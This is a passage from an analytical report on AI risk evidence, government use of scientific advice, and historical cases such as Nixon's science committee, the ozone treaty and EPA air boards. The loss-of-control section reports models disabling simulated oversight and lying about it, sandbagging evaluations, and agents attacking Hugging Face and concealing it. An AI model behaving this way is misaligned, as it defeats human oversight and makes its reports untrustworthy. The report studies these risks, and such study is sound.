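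The accord more closely matched what companies were prepared to accept. Johnson described it as a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry", and the signatories could agree to its audits knowing that they would pick the auditors. Trump came closest to international oversight when he agreed with Xi Jinping that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement on television, but neither government put it in a written statement.

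But Anthropic wanted more, and pitched a draft bill on catastrophic risk to lawmakers. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* quotes the bill's definition of such a risk, which has the same thresholds as California's SB 53. A federal law based on the draft would therefore borrow from a state law that academics had helped to shape.

The libertarian Cato Institute likes the clear threshold for a different reason. It argues that the White House has already applied its evaluation framework arbitrarily, and that a president with broad power to shut down models could use that power against companies he dislikes. It wants the government to justify any shutdown before a judge. Risk scientists who want binding rules should take this concern seriously, because Trump's officials would enforce those rules until 2029.

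## Did the scientists' case grow stronger or weaker as their access changed?

The evidence on cyberattacks became much stronger after January 2025, mostly while scientists had less access to Washington. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. On loss of control, AI agents have now done some of the things scientists warned about, but the outcome scientists fear most has not happened.

The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report allow a comparison of the evidence a year apart. The UK government (2025) published the first on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump took office, but writing ended on 5 December 2024, so it describes what scientists knew under Biden. The second came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire, and uses evidence from before December 2025. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.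 Neither edition covers the tests and break-ins of 2026.

| When | New evidence | Scientists' access at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Models can do easy and moderately hard hacking tasks | Biden's order is in force |
| November 2025 | A developer reports that hackers automated most of a break-in with its models | The US institute has become CAISI; UK AISI has more money |
| April and May 2026 | A model completes UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network | AISI publishes its results; the White House removes CAISI's new director |
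| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | CAISI is under orders not to publish assessments |
| September 2026 | Research groups report more sites that the agents had used | Three outside scientists are due to brief senators |

Access also affects how much evidence exists. A government that keeps testers away from models will hear about fewer dangers and may find that reassuring.

### Cyberattacks

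In the first edition, Bengio wrote that AI could handle cybersecurity tasks of low or medium complexity. Researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software flaws on their own. With human help, AI had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Hackers working for governments were still exploring how they could use AI.

A year later, Bengio reported strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in real operations. In a DARPA competition, one system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer said an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Outsiders would find that estimate hard to check.

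AI systems were still uneven at hacking. One finished in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. AI systems tended to lose track of long attacks, and nobody had reported one carrying out a real attack from start to finish.

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to succeed, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

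In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be partly luck. The change from no successes to several is harder to attribute to luck, especially as models from two companies succeeded within weeks.

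The simulated company network had no active defenders or monitoring for intruders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* therefore reported that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. AISI has since been building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

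The agents' unprompted attack on Hugging Face in July answered part of this objection, because the target was a real company. One break-in doesn't show how often agents would succeed against a bank or a power company, but Bengio's statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack looked out of date within six months.

The scientists warned that AI would make serious cyberattacks easier, and this has now been observed. It is still unclear whether AI has made attacks more common or more damaging overall. Bengio cites a security firm's figure that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose 87 per cent in a year, but he thinks AI was probably a secondary cause of the rise in such attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

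### Biological weapons

The evidence in the first edition came mostly from written tests. When evaluators compared plans for producing biological threats, they preferred those by OpenAI's o1 model to those by experts with PhDs 72 per cent of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent for GPT-4. OpenAI raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from low to medium.

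OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, and the model sometimes left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment. Nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work with a model's help. Bengio warned that someone with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out.

By the second edition, the tests covered more practical knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments, a skill people usually learn in the lab. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they lacked definitive evidence of the danger but could not rule it out. Their caution was sensible, but it doesn't show that novices could build a weapon with these models.

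Bengio called the evidence from studies of people mixed. In one recent study, models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that resembled steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no benefit, though some were small and all used weaker models. Researchers depend on these harmless substitutes because working on real weapons could break national security laws or international treaties.

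A later randomised trial tested 153 novices in the laboratory, some of them with help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people compared with five. The difference was not statistically significant.

This result counts against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist. With so few people finishing, the trial can't rule out a smaller benefit. It didn't test the models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial that did.

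Beginners may not be the greatest concern. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps beginners or makes trained people more efficient, and the trial tested only beginners. Specialised biological models have also improved. Researchers used one to design a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria rather than people. Only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools surveyed had any safeguards.

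The scientists' case is therefore stronger on the knowledge that models contain, but the best direct evidence so far does not support the claim that novices can use that knowledge in a laboratory.

### Loss of control

In January 2025 Bengio called loss of control a hypothetical future scenario and reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it. Some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved governments' attention because the harm could be so severe.

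The second edition has the same conclusion about existing systems but much more experimental evidence. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

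Models had also become better at recognising tests. While answering test questions, o3 wrote that it might be in a test and considered whether to do badly on purpose so that it would be deployed. Such behaviour is worrying in itself, and it also makes reassuring test results less reliable, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Training models against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it, and penalising it could teach a model to hide it.

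Bengio set out three conditions for loss of control: AI systems need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Most of the evidence up to 2025 came from laboratories, often from situations researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it, which provided some evidence on all three from outside the laboratory. Sceptics can no longer truthfully say, as they could before July, that models misbehave only in artificial experiments with no real victims.

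But the incident did not meet Bengio's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. Nobody has reported that OpenAI was unable to shut the agents down. The attack also doesn't show that agents could keep themselves running for long on computers their developer does not control. In tests described in the second edition, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Those tests are now old enough to need repeating.

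It is also unclear whether the agents had goals of their own. They may only have been pursuing the test's goal by means that nobody wanted. Bengio calls a related problem "goal misspecification", in which developers or users give a system an imperfect substitute for what they want. Even without goals of its own, a much more capable system could do serious damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal. The scientists' argument has never depended on the system being conscious.

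Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), criticised the first edition for concentrating on technical fixes. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, its managers and the laws around it, and that engineers cannot achieve it through the model alone. On this view, the test environment's failure to contain the agents was as much a part of the July incident as the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI could have been safer that month without changing the model.

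Dobbe's objection is good, and Bengio's third condition partly answers it. But the agents' behaviour is no less important, because they would still have been trying to get out even if better containment had protected Hugging Face.

Real incidents now support the claim that AI systems can act against their operators' intentions in serious ways. The experiments and the break-in lend some support to the claim that such systems could permanently escape human control, but nobody has observed such an escape, and experts still disagree about how likely it is.

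### How soon?

Progress has often surprised the scientists themselves. In December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio admitted in a late note to the first edition that he and many other experts had recently thought this was out of reach.

Experts have not come much closer to agreement since the first edition, in which some thought that severe risks were decades away and others expected harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years. The second edition contains four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today. Bengio considered it plausible that progress would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Presenting such a wide range is honest, but a minister could use it to justify almost any timetable.

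The measurements have changed faster than the forecasts. *First key update* (2025), the Australian government's copy of an update that Bengio's team published in October, reported significant improvements in mathematics, coding and scientific research. By the second edition, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Results from AISI in May showed that a new version of the same model could change AISI's estimates without a new release.

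This is evidence against the prediction that AI's abilities would level off by 2026. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because experts also disagree about how future systems will behave and where people will use them. Someone can accept every result on hacking and still think companies will notice dangerous behaviour in time, though the companies' late disclosures in 2026 should make that person less confident.

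### How much evidence is enough?

By 2025 the dispute had moved from what the evidence showed to how much evidence governments should wait for before acting. When Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said that AI rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that little scientific evidence showed advanced models would cause mass casualties. The same year, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, published an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, arguing that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

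A rule based on a mistaken forecast can waste money, protect large companies from competitors and be hard to repeal. The biology trial illustrates why checking forecasts matters, since models that did very well on written tests gave beginners no measurable advantage in the laboratory.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and past records don't show a disaster that has never happened before, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth.

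Casper and his co-authors also compare the call for more evidence with tactics that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess which is about tobacco, which about climate and which about AI. They add that five of the 17 researchers, including Li, had company ties that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them.

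The comparison with tobacco is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong about AI. By 1965 doctors could point to many sick smokers, whereas nobody in early 2025 could point to an AI system that had escaped human control. People with no financial stake in AI also asked for better evidence, and they deserved a substantive answer.

The point about disclosure has held up much better, because outside researchers were the first to report some of the 2026 incidents. If officials had waited for companies to volunteer the evidence, they would have learned about those incidents later or perhaps never.

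Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules. Their position is closer to their opponents' than the tone of the argument suggests. The 17 researchers also favoured incident reporting and monitoring, though they did not say what regulators should do about either. California's SB 53 is a fair example of the common ground, since it requires developers to report incidents without limiting what they may build.

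In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, help scientists reach agreement on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. Bommasani calls Bengio's report the best available collection of evidence for AI policy, but points out that its main job is to gather evidence, including any agreement that already exists. He wants NeurIPS to follow the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists look for agreement by discussion rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms for how likely something is and record the dissent.

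Standard terms would be an improvement, because a minister who reads that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" cannot tell whether half of the experts expect it or only a few. Bengio's team could adopt such terms without waiting for a conference.

NeurIPS is a less obvious choice to run the process. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference, according to Casper and colleagues. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this. Speed may be the bigger difficulty. The climate panel has produced six main assessments in 37 years, but parts of Bengio's second edition were out of date within months. A conference could try something quicker and narrower, such as a yearly statement on the latest test results.

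The right standard of evidence probably differs by risk. For cyberattacks, the evidence already justifies compulsory testing of the most capable models, and waiting for proof of how much damage AI has added would gain little. For biological weapons, governments could fund larger trials with current models, including some with trained biologists, before deciding how far to restrict legitimate research. Loss of control is the hardest case because conclusive evidence might arrive only when it is too late to act. That is a good reason to require prompt incident reports and outside access to the records now. Whether it also justifies a pause in development depends on how likely someone thinks the worst outcome is, which experts have not settled.

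## What do theories of expert advice and earlier cases predict?

Between 2023 and 2026, the evidence on AI risk, the governments in power and the news all changed, sometimes within weeks of each other, so the order of events can't show on its own why officials listened to scientists when they did. Research on expert advice suggests four explanations, each of which predicts something different about AI: a government takes advice because it already wants that advice, because the evidence is strong, because an event forces it to address the subject, or because the advice is easy to use. Three earlier cases suggest that officials who dislike their advisers can get rid of them quickly, but that policy depends heavily on who else can act, such as a legislature or another government.

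### Experts who share a view

The standard account of how experts influence governments is *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, which opened a journal issue on knowledge and power. It describes "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts whose knowledge policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They differ from lobbies, which may share values without agreeing on causes, and from professions, which may agree on causes without sharing values. Haas also expected members, unlike a lobby, to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes.

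In his account, specialists gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask specialists. The specialists explain the causes and likely consequences, which narrows the options that look sensible. Some of them then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can persist after the officials who first consulted them have left.

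Bengio, Hinton and Russell probably belong to an epistemic community, since they all fear a catastrophe, roughly agree on what could cause it and want to slow or constrain the most powerful systems. The contributors to the International AI Safety Report as a group do not, because some of them doubt predictions of catastrophe. Haas drew a similar distinction within economics. He thought economists as a whole were only a profession, but that a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, could be an epistemic community.

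*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the theory to AI researchers before ChatGPT was released. It listed access to top decision-makers in politics and companies among the sources of their influence, and predicted that these sources would last. The committee closures of 2025 are a fair test of that prediction.

Haas also warned that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to decide on political grounds. If he is right, scientists should have more influence on policy about cyberattacks, where the evidence is fairly clear, than on policy about loss of control, where experts disagree. This difference should appear even within a single government, which makes the prediction one of the easier ones to check.

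Cross (2013) hypothesized in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that more cohesive epistemic communities will have more influence. This may not apply to AI safety, where outsiders sometimes see the community's cohesion as a fault.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that cohesion in an ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They looked at how people enter the field and produce knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, the community grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the field's projects, and the community survived his company's bankruptcy.

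Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of the community they studied keep their influence because they have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. This is similar to Haas's point about experts taking jobs in ministries. If the argument is right, losing an advisory seat will matter less than losing staff posts. The ethnography deserves somewhat less weight because its journal issue also set out to question the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence, as Hendrix noted in *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power*. The community it describes also includes company employees as well as outside AI risk scientists.

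Evidence that meets a research community's own standards may not convince outsiders. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limits or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. The study was a small pilot, and Navaie did all the coding himself. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* made a related complaint, that researchers worried about existential risk had built an intellectual world outside universities and perhaps left some of academia's strengths behind.

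Experts can also lose influence because they succeeded. Cross recounts a study of the specialists who persuaded governments to include services in global trade talks, an idea governments had seen as risky. Once governments accepted it, the specialists' influence waned. A shrinking advisory role is therefore poor evidence of failure unless policy has also moved away from the advice.

### Events and open windows

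John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives events a much larger role. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately. A crisis or an election can bring them together for a short period, which he called a policy window. People who already have a proposal then present it as a solution to the current problem. If nobody has one ready, the window may close without a change in policy.

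Kingdon also found that researchers have more effect on which options officials consider than on which subjects officials take up. For AI, this suggests that a public incident will put severe risk on the agenda, and that scientists will influence the response mainly through measures they had already drafted. An election opens a window for a policy's opponents as well as its supporters, so Kingdon's theory fits the events of early 2025 about as well as those of summer 2026.

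Haas agreed that officials often look for help only after a crisis or shock, but he added that research can itself provide the shock when it makes the news. This makes evidence hard to separate from events, for example when a laboratory test both alarms a minister and makes headlines.

Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* used similar reasoning to argue that AI would probably cause medium-sized harms before very large ones, and that the medium-sized harms would draw attention to the risks anyway. Early campaigning had therefore gained less than it seemed, and had helped to create an organised and well-funded opposition. If so, advocates would have done better to prepare proposals for use after an accident. This assumes that the smaller harms come before a catastrophe and that officials recognise them as a warning.

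### Governments that want an endorsement

Christina Boswell, who studied immigration policy in Europe, doubted that governments use research mainly to improve their decisions. In *The political functions of expert knowledge* (2008), she argued that they are just as likely to value it for showing that they can make sound decisions or for supporting a policy they already prefer. Her later book, *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, opens with the question of why governments give research so much weight, citing the British Labour government elected in 1997, which emphasised "evidence-based" policy.

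Only the second of Boswell's reasons matches the common suspicion that ministers appoint experts to endorse decisions they have already made. A minister with that aim should choose experts who agree with her and quote them selectively. A government that wants to look competent has less need to choose so carefully. It can commission a thorough report from independent scientists, announce it at a summit and then ignore it, because the benefit came from commissioning it. In either case, the scientists may gain access to the government without influencing its decisions.

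Haas accepted that officials sometimes seek advice to justify a policy, and that they can blame the experts if it fails. They can also cite uncertain figures as a reason to wait. But he thought that experts called in for political reasons sometimes imposed their own views. A government's receptiveness may therefore explain why a scientist gained access, but not everything that happened afterwards.

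### Advice that is easy to use

The fourth explanation comes from a British workshop on how people interact with AI. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons brought together 13 people from universities, regulators, think tanks, civil society and companies to discuss what behavioural researchers could learn from the AI safety community's early success. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), the resulting paper, credits that community with giving policymakers numbers, recommending specific steps such as red-teaming exercises, and proposing modular additions to existing rules instead of sweeping new ones.

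The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it rests on the impressions of thirteen people and nobody compared successful proposals with failed ones. Pi and colleagues measured success by the growing number of safety institutes and summits, which are mostly forms of access. They also conceded that the public sensation around existential risk may have helped. The explanation is still worth testing because it predicts that the small, specific parts of the scientists' advice that fit existing institutions should survive a hostile government.

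Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggested a strategy based on a similar idea: advocates could treat a government's interest in AI safety as fixed and look for proposals that also serve its other goals. For example, a government interested in growth might fund AI-assisted vaccine research, which could also protect people against an engineered pathogen. According to the article, the second benefit must be genuine.

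A specific, practical proposal could succeed because it is easy to use or because the government already wanted the growth it promises. It is hard to tell which reason applies when the government gives up little by adopting the proposal. A specific, practical measure that the government does not want is a better test of whether ease of use matters.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | One report reaches different governments in the same month | New results reach an unchanged government | A public incident occurs | What would count against it |
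|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive governments | Treatment follows what each government already wanted | Little changes unless the results suit existing plans | Officials use it to justify their existing aims | An unsympathetic government adopts a costly measure the scientists proposed |
| Strong evidence | Treatment is similar | Uptake rises, most where experts agree | It matters for what it reveals about the risk | Governments ignore strong results and act on weaker ones |
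| Events | Treatment is similar until one country has an incident | Little changes if the results stay out of the news | Officials act suddenly, then lose interest | Policy moves without an incident, or ignores a large one |
| Ease of use | Small, specific proposals do well everywhere | Uptake rises where a ready measure comes with the results | Officials pick up measures that someone has already drafted | Sweeping proposals do as well as modest ones |

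The second edition of the International AI Safety Report comes close to the comparison in the first column, because it reached about 30 governments at once in February 2026. However, most of the leading developers are based in the United States, so the American and British governments could treat the same text differently for reasons unrelated to their attitude to scientists.

Washington is the better case for the next two columns because the same president was in office from January 2025 to the end of 2026, while Britain changed prime minister in July 2026. The timing also helps a little. The UK institute's results on Mythos Preview came three months before the attack on Hugging Face, so any policy change between the two cannot be a response to the attack, though it could still be a response to the publicity around Mythos.

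Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that each institute's renaming and each new summit theme had its own cause, so it would be a mistake to count them all as support for one explanation.

### Nixon's science committee

President Dwight Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The historian Zuoyue Wang argues in *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) that its members' main contribution was scepticism about what technology could do. This scepticism became a problem for Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969 and wanted to build a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner.

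The evidence against both projects was fairly good. Physicists argued that an attacker could defeat the missile defences with decoys or extra warheads. In 1969, a government panel led by Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, advised against further funding for the airliner because of its noise and poor economics. According to Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the administration kept the report confidential and continued to ask Congress for money. Garwin testified against the airliner anyway. Congress stopped funding it in March 1971, and the government released the report later that year after a lawsuit.

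In January 1973, after easily winning re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the whole committee and moved to abolish the White House science office. His stated aim was to shrink the presidential staff, and the Trump administration gave similar reasons for closing committees in 2025. The head of the National Science Foundation also became science adviser, but at a greater distance from the president. Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976.

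By then the scientists had won much of what they wanted. The United States had ended the airliner project and signed the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences. Cross recounts that Emanuel Adler, writing in Haas's journal issue, credited American arms control experts with persuading other countries to accept the idea. So the president who got rid of the committee had signed a treaty that many of its members favoured. His unwillingness to listen explains well why the scientists lost access, but it explains much less about the policy.

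Still, the treaty is weak evidence that strong expert advice persuaded the government, because Nixon also had political reasons to sign it. Missile defence was expensive, the Senate had come within one vote of blocking it in 1969, and he wanted better relations with Moscow.

AI differs from this case in ways that mostly make things harder for scientists. Members of Nixon's committee could see secret government data, whereas scientists who investigate AI often need data that belongs to companies. Congress stopped the airliner by refusing to fund it, but private investors fund frontier models. AI risk scientists did have less to lose in one respect, because few of them in January 2025 held positions comparable to those of Nixon's advisers, who had opposed him on particular projects while serving inside the White House.

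### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed such a loss at the time, but the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, under Jimmy Carter.

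Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, and his first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Anne Gorsuch, was sceptical of the theory. Work on further rules stalled. She left in 1983, and her successors took the subject up again. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

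Neither Reagan nor Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister throughout these years, liked regulation, yet both their governments changed course after better science arrived. This seems to fit the evidence explanation, since the same parties and leaders were in power, although new leadership at Reagan's EPA had also made the agency more receptive.

It is also unclear how much the ozone hole influenced the original agreement. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on models of the whole atmosphere and not on the hole, because scientists had not yet established its cause. The hole presumably still affected the public mood. Firm evidence that CFCs were responsible emerged around the time of the signing and in the following months, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. The stricter 1990 agreement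 is therefore better evidence than the original one that science can influence governments.

Ozone scientists' access to governments grew during the 1980s, as NASA and UN bodies organised large international reviews of the evidence. Haas counted these scientists among his epistemic communities, and noted that they helped to choose specific policies as well as define the problem. Their advice was easy to use because it concerned a few chemicals from a few manufacturers, so governments could write a percentage cut into a treaty and change it later. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, which gave the scientists a permanent role, whereas no treaty requires Bengio's report.

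DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986. CFCs were a small part of its business, and it could hope to sell substitutes. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has no comparable substitute for frontier models. Scientists could also measure ozone with instruments that all sides accepted, but there is no agreed measure of how close AI is to escaping human control. No government thought CFCs would decide the military balance between great powers.

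### The EPA's boards after 2017

The third case concerns fine particles in the air, which come from sources such as engines, power stations and fires. By 2017 large studies had linked them to early deaths, including in places that met the American limit, an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review the limit every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee.

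In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. He said this would make the committees more independent. The rule excluded many university researchers but not scientists who worked for the industries the agency regulates. A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded a panel of about 20 specialists who were helping the main committee review the evidence on particle pollution.

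The specialists reconvened anyway in October 2019, without the EPA, and recommended a limit of between 8 and 10 micrograms. The agency's own staff also concluded that the evidence called the existing limit into question. Most members of the official committee disagreed, and in December 2020 the EPA kept the limit at 12. Federal courts had ruled against Pruitt's ban on grant holders earlier that year, but too late to change the advice.

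Under Joe Biden, the EPA dismissed the members of the official committee and of the agency's main science board in 2021 and appointed new ones. In February 2024 it lowered the limit to 9. New studies had appeared by then, but the specialists dismissed by the earlier administration had recommended roughly that figure in 2019, using evidence that administration also had. Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest support for the view that advice is followed when the government is receptive to it. It also counts against ease of use as a complete explanation, because a number that fits straight into an existing rule is about as usable as advice can be.

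Boswell's account probably fits the behaviour of both administrations. Each changed the committee's membership before asking it for advice, and each received advice that suited its policy. We can therefore learn little from the official advice about what persuaded either government, though one committee may have judged the evidence better than the other. In January 2025 the EPA again dismissed the members of both boards.

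The specialists' unofficial report at least remained available until a government wanted it. AI scientists could hope for the same, but they would have less legal support. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set a limit and explain it, and anyone affected can challenge the result in court. No federal law requires a comparable decision about frontier models. Advice on air pollution also stays useful longer, because the particles and the people breathing them changed little between 2019 and 2024. A test of a frontier model may be out of date within months, so an AI scientist who waited four years for a receptive government would have to redo most of the work.
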